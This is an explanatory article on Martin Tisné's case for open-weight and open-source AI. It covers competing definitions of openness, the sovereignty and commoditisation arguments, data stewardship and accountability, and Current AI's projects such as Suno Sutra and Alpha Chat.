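# Martin Tisné's position on open-source and open-weight AI

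## Who Martin Tisné is and what he means by open AI

Martin Tisné is the chief executive of AI Collaborative, a philanthropic initiative on the democratic regulation of artificial intelligence. He is also the founder and board chair of Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI, which is AI built and governed for public benefit. He argues that open models, tools and data give countries and their citizens control over AI, and that closed products deny them that control. His argument bears on a long-running dispute in AI policy over whether developers should publish their models for anyone to download. Supporters expect more competition, better research and less dependence on a few suppliers. Opponents point out that a developer cannot take back a published model, whatever people do with it.

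Tisné came to AI from the campaign for open government. He directed the Transparency and Accountability Initiative, a collaborative of large donors, where he incubated the Open Government Partnership, whose member governments promise to work more openly. According to the partnership's profile page, *Martin Tisné*, he helped found it in 2010 and 2011 and sat on its steering committee until 2016. The Paris Peace Forum's speaker biography, *Martin Tisné*, names him as its founder, alongside the Obama White House. He also started the International Open Data Charter, which commits governments to releasing data for anyone to reuse. Silicon Flatirons' *Martin Tisné* also credits him with starting the G8's Open Data Charter and the G20's commitment to open data principles.

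He later led work on data and digital rights at Luminate, part of The Omidyar Group, the philanthropic network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. He became chief executive of AI Collaborative, another Omidyar initiative, in November 2023, according to the French think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He then served as envoy for public-interest AI to the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, where he founded Current AI. Data remains one of his subjects. The Centre for Communication Governance's podcast interview *Window of Opportunity* (2026) covers, among other topics, open data and data stewardship, in which a trusted body manages access to data on behalf of the people it concerns.

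Before 2023, most of what Tisné worked to open was information held by governments and donors. Unlike an aid budget, an AI model has several parts that are useful to outsiders in different ways, so opening one starts with deciding which parts to publish.

### The parts of an AI system

To make a large language model, a developer collects text, filters it with code, and runs training code that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the text well. It then trains the model further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. The developer can publish the weights and keep everything else private. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and much of what companies market as open AI is of this kind.

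*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) describes what access to each of these parts makes possible. The table draws on those descriptions and sets them beside Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion weights that the French company Mistral released in December 2025. The last column follows the European Open Source AI Index, which checks models part by part.

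| Part | What an outsider can do with it | Public for Mistral Large 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model, fine-tune it for another task or language, study its internals | Yes, before and after fine-tuning |
| Training data | Look for bias, hate speech and gaps in what the model learned from | No information |
| Fine-tuning data | See how the developer shaped the model's answers | No information |
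| Training code | Repeat the training, or train again on other data | None found |
| Documentation | Learn where the data came from, what the model is for and how the developer tested it | No datasheet, preprint or paper |
| Licence | Know what the law allows | Yes, Apache-2.0, a standard open source licence |

A ministry that downloads Mistral Large 3 can run it on its own servers, keep its citizens' questions there, fine-tune the model on its own statutes, and keep using it if Mistral goes out of business. The licence lets it pass the result on to others. The ministry can also test the model as much as it likes, but it cannot find out what went into the training, including how much of the text was in its own language or whether anyone's medical records were included. The training data may also have included questions from public benchmarks, in which case good scores on them prove little.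 If the ministry finds a bias, it can train against it but cannot trace it to a source. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, a reference page for developers, lists the collection, labelling and properties of the training data as "Undisclosed".

Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the index on the day of the release, accused Mistral of "open-washing" and concluded that without documented data nobody can truly evaluate the model's performance or test its legal compliance. His claim about performance goes too far, since a ministry can learn a good deal about how the model will serve it by testing it on unpublished questions. His claim about compliance is more convincing, because some of the legal questions are about the data itself.

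A licence can also limit openness. Mistral released the weights of the successor model, Large 4, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Mistral presented its open releases as giving developers and institutions the power to "own, customize, and control their AI", but Large 4's licence is more restrictive than Large 3's. According to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), most users may still use, alter and share the model freely, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. This restriction applies to European cloud providers as well as American ones.

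### Tisné's definition and the Open Source Initiative's

Tisné defines open AI as AI models that are "freely available to use, study, modify and share". He adds that they "combine elements of" open science, open innovation, open data and open source. The definition comes from his essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*, which appeared in February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in Delhi.

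The four verbs have a history. They come from the free software movement, and the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, built version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on the same four freedoms. It then added a condition that Tisné does not have. To exercise the freedoms, a user must have the system in the form in which a developer would prefer to modify it, and for machine learning this means three things:

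- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code that the developer used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The condition also applies when a developer offers only a model or only weights. A developer who publishes only weights may call them open weights, but they are not open source weights under this definition.

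The third item is disputed because developers disagree about what counts as a model's source code. Some liken training to compilation, the step that turns a program's readable source into a file a machine can run. On that view, the training data is the source, and a model without it is no more open than a program without its code. Others reply that people routinely modify trained models without having seen the original data. The Open Source Initiative partly agrees with the second group. In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, it requires developers to share the data they may lawfully share and to disclose where others can find or buy the rest. If nobody may pass the data on, as with patient records, the developer must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. The organisation argues that always demanding all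 the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

Few well-known models meet even this standard. When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5, most of them from research groups. Meta's Llama 2, Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or because of their legal terms. The Open Source Initiative treats these results as a trial of the definition and does not certify models.

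Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a more recent count with a similar result. In August, analysts looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Mozilla prints the initiative's ten-point definition for software next to the count, but those points do not mention training data, so the finding must rest on the AI definition. The requirement can be met. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, opens the same report with a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. That model was evidently not among the sixteen.

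In 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* acknowledged that open weights have immediate value because they free adopters from a particular vendor. But it objected that the original developer's choices become everyone's defaults, and users cannot examine those choices.

### Openness by degree

When Tisné asks in the essay which parts of an AI system should and can be open, he cites in a footnote the 2024 framework by Basdevant and colleagues. Its authors thank him for his input. One of them, Ayah Bdeir, was then at Mozilla and is now chief executive of Current AI. She also worked on the sequel about safety, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025).

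Basdevant and colleagues deliberately gave their framework no pass mark. They sort earlier proposals into three kinds. The Open Source Initiative's is binary, classing a system as either open or not. Others award a score, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index with its 100 indicators. Others use a gradient, like the researcher Irene Solaiman's six levels of access, which run from fully closed to fully open, with downloadable weights one level below fully open. Basdevant and colleagues instead describe a system along many dimensions at once. Each dataset, piece of code and set of weights can be more or less open, and so can the accompanying documentation, safeguards and licence. The framework covers systems whose weights are at least downloadable, which includes Mistral Large 3, a model that is open on weights and licence but closed on data.

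*Europe and Open Source AI Beyond Licenses* (2026) recommends that the European Union fund only AI that meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, and reward openness beyond that minimum. To measure the additional openness, it points to the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which ranks models in three classes by how many of their parts are public.

Tisné's definition sets no threshold for openness and no scale for measuring it. This makes it hard to classify a common kind of model, one with open weights and undisclosed training data. Mistral Large 3, for example, is free to use, modify and share, but whether it is free to study depends on what "study" means. Researchers can examine its weights and outputs, but they will not learn from them how the model came to be what it is. The second half of the definition does not settle this, because "elements of" sets no minimum. Large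 3 has an element of open source in its licence but nothing that resembles open data. Large 4 also raises doubt about the word "freely", since some companies must ask Mistral first.

Tisné does not settle any of this in the essay or in any other known statement. His examples do not help either, because the only two models he names when he explains what a model is, GPT-4 and Claude, are both closed, and he names no model that he considers open.

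Tisné also uses "open data" loosely. The term usually means data that anyone may use and share, and it has that meaning in the charters he worked on. But his example in the essay is a cure for breast cancer, for which models would need privacy-preserving access to patients' treatment records and probably to genetic data, which no one would publish. A strict demand for open data would rule out the model he hopes for. The Open Source Initiative wrote its rule on unshareable data for medical cases like this one, and Tisné could adopt it without giving anything up.

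If undisclosed data disqualifies a model, none of Mozilla's sixteen releases is open in Tisné's sense, and the countries he addresses would have to rely on a small group of research models. If it does not, they have plenty of models to choose from but cannot inspect how those models were made. Mozilla counts eight open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many different models.

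### The four-layer stack

Tisné uses "open" of whole stacks as well as of models. The AI stack, in his account, is what it takes to build, run and scale AI applications, and he divides it into four layers:

- infrastructure, which is the hardware, such as the processors called GPUs, and the cloud platforms that run on it;
- models, together with the tools to service them;
- data, both for training the models and for running them;
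- applications, where a model meets its professional or public users.

Tisné argues that almost no country can control all four, so each has to work out which parts to open, which to develop with others and which to build at home.

His definition of openness covers only models. He does not explain what an open data centre or an open application would be, although Basdevant and colleagues list components that could be open, including drivers and compilers below the model and system prompts and usage logs above it. A government can also control one layer without controlling the others. KIberblick reports that the standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, so a government that holds the weights still has to buy or rent hardware from an American supplier.

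Later in Tisné's essay, the list becomes hardware, infrastructure, model and applications, without data. This is probably a slip, since he discusses data at length elsewhere in the piece. But where data is placed affects how a model's openness is described. Basdevant and colleagues put datasets inside the model, alongside code and weights, so anyone using their framework has to consider a model's data when describing how open it is. Tisné makes data a separate layer. In his diagram, the model layer can be open while the data layer is closed, as with Mistral Large 3, yet his definition of an open model includes open data.

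## His case for open models, open data and accountability

Tisné's argument for openness starts from what a full stack costs. In his essay for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, he writes that only the United States and China can aspire to control every layer of AI, because every other country lacks some of the money, technology, expertise or energy. The rest follows in three steps:

- A country that relies on a few foreign suppliers is fragile, because their choices determine what it can do.
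- Openness reduces that fragility: "The more open the stack, the more resilient it is."
- Other countries should therefore give up on complete national stacks, share an open one, and adapt it to their own history, culture and public needs.

Tisné's argument depends on defining AI sovereignty as resilience, a country's ability to keep using and adapting AI whatever a few suppliers decide. Governments often use the term to mean owning data centres and models. He would have a state share or own parts of the AI stack where it can, and accept dependence on a foreign supplier where the risk is smaller than the cost of replacing that supplier.

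"Non-aligned" comes from the Cold War, when India, Egypt, Yugoslavia and others refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. Tisné applies it to what he calls middle powers, meaning any interested country other than the United States and China. He argues that France, Germany, Nigeria, India and Morocco have more in common with one another on AI than with either superpower. He asks them to have enough partners that no single one can dictate terms, and those partners can be American or Chinese. Tisné adds a paragraph to explain that the term is unrelated to "AI alignment", the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend.

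The second step is the weakest, and Tisné himself gives a reason to doubt it. He complains that open source AI is badly underfunded and that volunteers maintain many of the components everything else depends on. Such a stack is fragile even though it is open. Openness lets someone else take over an abandoned component, but the work still has to be paid for.

He also answers critics who say that sovereignty holds back innovation. He replies that buying closed products and getting locked into a vendor's terms is "monopolistic", and that monopolies kill innovation. He has a fair point about lock-in, since a customer that has built its systems around one supplier will find it very expensive to leave, but "monopolistic" is an overstatement. The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, and they compete hard.

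### Whether models are becoming commodities

Tisné argues that AI models of comparable capability are well on the way to becoming commodities, products like copper or wheat that buyers will take from any producer. If he is right, a country loses little by using a shared open model and can spend its money on data and applications, where he thinks the value lies. He grants that important differences remain at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time.

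How much a country gives up by choosing an open model depends partly on how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, then found when a publicly available closed model had first scored as high. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

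Other measurements give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of seventeen benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the figure from private tests is probably the better guide for a buyer with unusual documents.

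A short average lag can hide a large difference on a particular task. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, immediately topped a ranking for building website interfaces. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points, which under the usual formula means that graders would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of direct comparisons. On a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens (the word fragments that models process), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Those two models are interchangeable for a ministry that wants a chatbot for opening hours and tax forms, but not for a court that wants to search enormous case files.

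The commodity claim is thus true of a growing list of tasks, though new and valuable ones always fall outside it. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, describes a cycle in which the best closed models make new tasks possible and costs collapse once an open model can do them. Tisné's exception for the frontier allows for this. His case requires only that most public services can use models that are already cheap, and the evidence supports this. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 17% named inadequate model performance as an obstacle, and 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing. In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

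Tisné adds that scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power and data, matter mostly at the frontier. He would put the money into data and open source, and he points to smaller models for local uses. Krikorian describes one such model, which diagnoses cassava plants for East African farmers and is small enough to run on their phones, even offline. Lambert also expects investment in efficient, specialised open models to grow (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

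Countries that adopt cheap models do not necessarily capture the value from them. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, agrees in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that the advantage increasingly lies outside the weights, in deployment infrastructure, safety tools and compliance systems. It says the leading closed providers already have these, while most European organisations would have to build them. So a country could adopt a free model and still buy the infrastructure and tools it needs from the companies it wanted to stop depending on.

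### Whether openness gives a country control

Many of the strongest open models come from China, one of the two powers that Tisné wants other countries to depend on less. By Mozilla's count, seven of the eight open-weight models in OpenRouter's August top ten were Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen. CFG warns that adopting such models uncritically "simply substitutes one dependency for another".

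However, a government depends less on a company whose weights it has downloaded than on one that sells it access to a closed model. The seller can raise the price, change the model overnight or cut the government off. Once a government has downloaded published weights, the company can't do any of this to it, and the government can keep running and adapting its copy through a trade war or a bankruptcy. This is a real gain in resilience as Tisné defines it.

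It covers only the model the government already has. New generations arrive every few months, so a copy that nobody improves soon falls behind, and the original developer decides whether to publish the next one and on what terms. Mistral, for example, tightened its licence for Large 4. A government can protect itself by staying ready to switch, and Raschka's figures give an idea of how far behind the replacement might be. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than Kimi. CFG puts Mistral's models six to twelve months behind the leading American and Chinese systems. Switching also doesn't address what the developer built into the model during training, which the government cannot fully check without the training data.

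A downloaded model is useless without machines to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single processor can hold in memory. CFG estimates that the European Union has 5 to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%. The poorer countries Tisné addresses have much less than Europe.

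Tisné thinks governments worry too much about data centres, but he calls data centres necessary, so he cannot dismiss this objection. His better answer is that countries can use smaller models. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server scores ten points below the overall leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the best that runs on a single processor scores 23 points below. A ministry can afford one server but may find it harder to get the staff. In the same report, Mozilla found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and it blames the tooling rather than the models.

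The third objection is about market power. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that open releases leave the industry largely as concentrated as before. Outsiders may be able to inspect, reuse and extend a model, but a few companies still control the computing power, the data and the main development tools, and can profit from improvements that others make for free. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute and West helps to lead it. The Centre for Communication Governance lists the institute among the organisations that Tisné helped set up.

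Tisné asks for investment in open source and data, but he does not claim that openness alone will break up this concentration. He also wants states to shape the market by deciding which parts of the stack to own, which to open and where to tolerate dependence. His example is open banking in the United Kingdom, where the competition authority ordered the largest banks to let customers share their account data with rival services. This example supports public intervention better than it supports open models, because Moonshot and Mistral publish their weights voluntarily and can stop.

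The essay does not specify how much states should spend or what they should require of companies. CFG is more specific. It would steer part of the EU's roughly €2 trillion in annual public procurement towards European developers of open-weight models, without requiring openness where closed models are clearly better. Such a policy would address market power in a way that downloading Kimi does not. Openness alone gives a country a fallback and some bargaining power, which is more than a customer of a closed service has, but it can be part of a strategy for control only when combined with such a policy.

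### Access to data without publication

Open banking also resembles what Tisné wants for personal data. Banks gave approved firms access to customers' transactions, with the customers' consent, but did not publish them. Tisné wants many more people to be able to use data for AI, under conditions that the people concerned find trustworthy. He contrasts the slow progress towards this with progress in hardware, where the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years for a decade, a thirty-two-fold increase.

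In his breast cancer example, models would have to learn which treatment works for which patient. That takes records of each patient's treatment and whether the cancer came back. Genetic differences may explain why a drug that cured one woman failed another. Learning this for rare forms of the disease would require records from many hospitals, probably in several countries.

Patients have good reason to hesitate. Tisné mentions insurance rates, mortgage applications and job security, which could all suffer if the wrong organisation learned of a high cancer risk. Removing names is weak protection because a genome itself identifies a person. It also contains information about sisters and daughters who never agreed to share it.

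That last problem has been central to Tisné's writing on data for years. In *It's time for a bill of data rights* (2018), he rejected the popular idea that people should own their data. He wrote that an organisation can use data about other people to draw conclusions that affect you, even if you refuse consent. He proposed rights over how others use data. The privacy association IAPP reported that these included protection against unreasonable surveillance and hidden manipulation.

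Tisné (2020), in *The Data Delusion*, developed the argument with a comparison to carbon dioxide. A neighbour's exhaust and a distant factory's smoke affect a person more than her own emissions do, and in the same way other people's data affect her more than her own. He distinguished three kinds of harm:

- individual harm, as when an employer rejects someone because of data about her age;
- inferred harm, as when researchers train a system on some people's dating photos and others then use it to guess a stranger's sexuality;
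- optimised harm, as when a video service that maximises viewing steers people towards extreme material.

He argued that data protection law deals reasonably well with the first kind and badly with the other two, because it depends on identifying one person whose data someone mishandled. Each person's provable loss is also small. Facebook earned about $10 per daily user in 2018, but its total profit was $22 billion.

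Individual consent forms cannot prevent collective harm, so an organization has to act for the group, and data stewardship is meant to provide one. Tisné mentions data trusts and other forms without choosing among them, and says that few if any have reached a useful scale. In the cancer case, a trust with patients on its board could decide which research teams get access and for what purpose. It could require them to train their models inside a secure system so that no records leave, forbid any use by insurers or employers, and take violators to court. Tisné asks for investment in both technology that separates data from models and governance that people trust.

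Combining Tisné's views on data with his views on models creates a difficulty. Even if the trust works perfectly, once the researchers publish the finished model's weights, an insurer could download the model and use it to estimate the cancer risk of applicants who never gave the trust any data. The trust would have protected the records without preventing these inferences, and Tisné has argued since 2018 that inferences cause much of the harm. He does not say in the essay whether a model trained on stewarded data should be open. Laws on what insurers may do with such predictions would help whether or not the model was open. Without those laws, the trust would have a strong reason to keep the weights private.

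### Inspecting systems and tracking their effects

Tisné argues that outsiders should be able to inspect the systems that affect them. In *The Data Delusion* he proposed a law requiring firms and governments to open the data and source code behind high-risk algorithms. This goes further than publishing weights, which would leave out the training data and the code. The law would also apply to any high-risk system, whether or not its developer released it, so it would cover the closed models that his case for open stacks does not address.

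Tisné also argues that the public needs regular evidence of how AI affects people. In a July 2025 Bluesky thread about the AI for Good summit, he wrote that governance begins with "the outcomes that matter to people" and with knowing what works and what does not. His more specific 2020 proposal was that, before deploying an algorithm, firms and governments should publish an assessment of how it affects different groups, and renew that assessment on a regular schedule.

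A welfare office might use an open-weight model to pick out claims for fraud investigation. Researchers can download the same model without the office's permission and give it pairs of claims that differ only in the applicant's name. If it flags the claims with foreign names more often, they have found an important bias. But they are testing the model as its developer published it, and the office may have fine-tuned it, written its own instructions, or set its own threshold for suspicion. Researchers would also need the office's files to learn how many families lost their benefits by mistake, or whether officials overruled the model.

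Open weights can make effects harder to track. A company that runs a closed model on its own machines has records of how people use it, though it seldom has to publish them. When thousands of organisations run their own copies of a model, nobody has records of all the use. Regular public evidence would therefore require organisations that use AI to report on its effects, whichever model they use. France's Digital Republic Law, which Tisné cites as a possible blueprint, takes this approach to decisions by public bodies. It gives people access to the data behind an automated decision, the weight given to each factor, and how much automation contributed to the result.

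In 2020 Tisné called transparency necessary but not sufficient for accountability. He said the public must also have a real say before an algorithm goes into use, and someone must be able to punish violations. He noted that half of Europe's data protection regulators had five or fewer technical experts. A regulator with so few experts could have full access to open models and still lack the staff to examine them.

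## How Current AI puts openness into practice

Tisné launched Current AI at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, with $400 million in commitments. The MacArthur Foundation's launch press release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and Tisné's AI Collaborative. Eight more countries, including Germany, Kenya, Morocco and Chile, promised support, though not necessarily financial support. The longer-term target is $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation.

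In his launch statement, Tisné said there was "a critical window" for shaping AI, which could widen access to jobs, healthcare and education. He promised that Current AI would "drive a shift towards open, people-first technologies". In Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025), he also said that countries other than the United States and China were more "in the same boat" than they thought. He developed this idea into non-alignment a year later. President Macron put France first in his statement. He expected Current AI to help build French and European AI ecosystems, and mentioned innovation in the rest of the world last.

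The partners set three priorities:

- data, meaning wider access to valuable local datasets in fields such as media, healthcare and education;
- openness, meaning open standards and tools that keep AI accessible, adaptable and inclusive;
- accountability, meaning transparency, auditing and public engagement.

"Openness" thus covered standards and tools. The partners neither promised to release open models nor specified which parts of a model a developer would have to publish. Under "data", they promised access rather than publication, which fits what Tisné wants for medical records.

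Current AI had no permanent head for most of its first year. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and advertised for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir took the job in January 2026. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla and earlier founded littleBits, a company that sold electronic parts for children to snap together. Tisné chairs the board, while Bdeir runs the organisation and does most of the work of explaining its products to the public. Her reasons for openness differ somewhat from his.

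### Bdeir's case for openness

Bdeir set out three premises in a 2026 interview with MIT Solve, a programme for social entrepreneurs, published by Graham, in *Open Source Is Mischief*:

- Technology governs every part of life, so everyone should have a say in its design. Few people will ever work for a Silicon Valley company, but anyone can have access to an open project.
- AI exists because people shared their work for decades. To close it off now is wrong, and abandons the method that produced the progress.
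- Technology is imperfect. Police forces, immigration departments and armies already use AI, and outsiders cannot examine its mistakes if it is closed.

The first premise is most convincing where outsiders know something the developer doesn't, as speakers of a neglected language do. It is weaker where taking part requires expensive computers. The second is an argument about fairness, but many people shared their work on terms that allowed closed products. The third is close to Tisné's argument about accountability and has the same limit, since an army can build a targeting system on an open model and still keep the system secret.

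The interviewer then asked how openness could win economically as well as morally. Bdeir replied that "we can't sell openness for its safety values on its own". She had learned this at littleBits, where the promise of smarter children didn't persuade parents to buy a toy, so the company marketed its toys as fun. She said the selling point for openness at the moment is resilience and sovereignty, because governments worry that political decisions in Washington will affect the companies they rely on. Current AI is trying to encourage this demand for resilience and sovereignty.

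Bdeir was talking about marketing and did not concede that openness is unsafe. But resilience is the core of Tisné's argument, while Bdeir uses it to make the case for openness more appealing. This difference could matter in practice, because a government that wants resilience may be satisfied with weights it can download and run, while Bdeir's third premise also requires the training data and documentation that would let someone trace a fault to its source.

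Bdeir also extends openness to devices, which Tisné's definition does not cover. In *Why AI hardware needs to be open*, she took OpenAI's purchase of the device company Io as a sign that a few people were once again designing the future in secret. At the Delhi summit in February 2026, she argued that lock-in starts with hardware, because start-ups build on a company's device, as they did with the iPhone, and come to depend on something they do not control.

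### Suno Sutra

Current AI's first product was Suno Sutra, a handheld computer that answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. Current AI made it with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit, which supplied the language models. Bhashini had little digital text to draw on when it built the models, so it sent people to work with translators and create some. Bdeir said the joint project took about six weeks.

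The two teams demonstrated the prototype in Delhi, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). Their sample application lets people with impaired vision take a photograph and ask about it in a language such as Hindi. One model turns the speech into text and another translates the text into English. A large language model then answers the question using the photograph, and the last steps translate the answer back and read it aloud. On stage, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar.

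To fit all this on a small computer, Bhashini stored the models' weights at lower precision, which usually reduces accuracy. Its general manager, Shalindra Pal Singh, said that accuracy had not dropped. He gave no measurements, and a test on three chocolate bars is weak evidence that someone could rely on the device to read a medicine label.

Abhishek Singh, the Indian official who organised the summit, overstated the prototype's openness when he called it "completely open source". It runs on Nvidia's Jetson, a proprietary platform, although Current AI's lead engineer said the software does not depend on it. In March, according to Rest of World, the partners still planned to publish the designs and instructions on GitHub. By July, The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* described the device as open-sourced. The speakers in Delhi did not name a licence or identify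 the large language model, and without those details a manufacturer cannot know whether it may copy and sell the whole device, models included. They invited developers to improve the device, with a prize that Bdeir put at $110,000. Asianet Newsable's *Vyoma Innovation Challenge* describes a contest that uses the device as its reference design.

Users' questions and photographs stay on the device, which protects privacy better than any promise from a cloud company. But the makers will not hear about wrong answers unless somebody reports them. The teams described no other safeguards, such as limits on what the models will answer.

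Translating through English also limits what the device can do for culture, which Bdeir wants Current AI to preserve along with language. She once asked an image generator for a flyer for an iftar, the meal that breaks the day's fast in Ramadan. The image showed orange hummus, small plates with hardly any food, and no water. She blamed training images that reflect Western ideas of the Middle East. Translation would not have helped, because the problem was what the model had learned. Suno Sutra gives Hindi speakers valuable access to a model in their own language, but that model may still have been trained on little about their lives.

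### Alpha Chat and AI Potluck

Alpha Chat is a more direct attempt at the shared open stack that Tisné recommends. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, assembled the chatbot in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as the model, safety tools or computing power. Current AI launched it in Geneva in July 2026. It is the first milestone of AI Potluck, a twelve-month Current AI project, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*. AI Potluck's *AI built and owned by the public* describes the aim as a product "assembled entirely out of open source components".

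The chatbot runs on Apertus, the fully open Swiss model that Krikorian uses to open Mozilla's report. EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, developed the model with ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, says anyone can build on it without asking permission. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open-weight models for provenance, openness, governance and multilingual ability. Mistral Large 3 would have done badly on provenance because its training data is undisclosed. Current AI's choice therefore followed a stricter standard than any Tisné has set out, though he has made no known statement about the choice.

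EPFL's listed criteria do not include general performance, which most ministries would put near the top. Alpha Chat shows that a small coalition can build a working chatbot on a fully open model, but it will need to be good as well as open for people to prefer it to the free closed chatbots they already use.

Alpha Chat's safeguards mostly protect users from the product itself. It does not present itself as a person or encourage people to keep chatting. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and which tools it calls on during a conversation, and they can delete all their data with one click. The Next Web mentions safety tools among the contributions but does not explain what they block. Current AI and its partners operate the service, and EPFL has no role in managing user data, so users have to trust the operators in a way that Suno Sutra's users do not. EPFL calls the chatbot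 open source without naming its licence. A second version came out by the end of October, and AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* presents it with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules."

In July, Current AI published a catalogue to find out what else an open stack needs. Willison (2026) reports in *Open Source AI Gap Map* that it describes 421 products in detail: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and only 20 hardware projects. Another 24,400 items have not yet been sorted. These counts don't measure quality, but they support Bdeir's view that hardware needs attention. The catalogue's three layers are infrastructure, model components and products, whereas Tisné's stack gives data its own layer.

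### Money committed and money spent

Current AI made its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. It gave $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Total spending was higher, since this excludes staff, Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat. The start was still slow, partly because Current AI had no permanent chief executive for eleven months. Abhishek Singh said in Delhi that he had been discussing with Tisné how Current AI would use its money, and had urged that it have something to show at the summit.

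Fundraising has been slow too. Current AI had $400 million in commitments in February 2025 and, according to The Next Web, just over that in July 2026. It would have to raise about $600 million a year from then on to reach $2.5 billion on schedule. EPFL says Current AI "is mobilizing $2.5 billion", but that figure is a target.

When TechCrunch asked Bdeir whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she answered that "scale is not always the measure" and called the opposite view the "Big Tech paradigm". This is fair for a language dataset, since the average grant of $800,000 can pay for a lot of recording and transcription. But in Delhi five months earlier, she had said that Current AI must match the dominant companies' financial scale and ambition to have a chance of being a real alternative. Her earlier answer is the right one for Current AI's stated mission, which is a complete stack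 from hardware to applications.

Some of Current AI's money comes from companies with an interest in closed products. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models and is one of the suppliers Tisné wants countries to depend on less. Bdeir replies that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", so they expect no financial return. They could still have influence, because a funder can decide not to give again. The conflict would be greatest if a grantee working on auditing, one of Current AI's focus areas, wanted to investigate a Google product. There is no sign so far that Google or Salesforce has steered Current AI's choices. France contributed €100 million, but without figures for the companies it is hard to judge how much Current AI depends on their money. If they left, anything it has already published would remain available, but a hosted chatbot would need someone to keep paying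 for the computers.

### Open release and community control

The four grants support datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data inside the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. The Next Web does not report the licences for any of this work, and the licence is crucial for the language datasets.

A dataset helps local developers most if they can download it freely, but then large companies can download it too. Bdeir complains that those companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context". She says missionaries' Bible translations became training data for some Indigenous languages before the communities had agreed. An unrestricted licence on a new dataset would allow the same companies to use it. Keeping the data inside the territory prevents them from doing so, but it also excludes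 a university or neighbouring community that might have used the data well.

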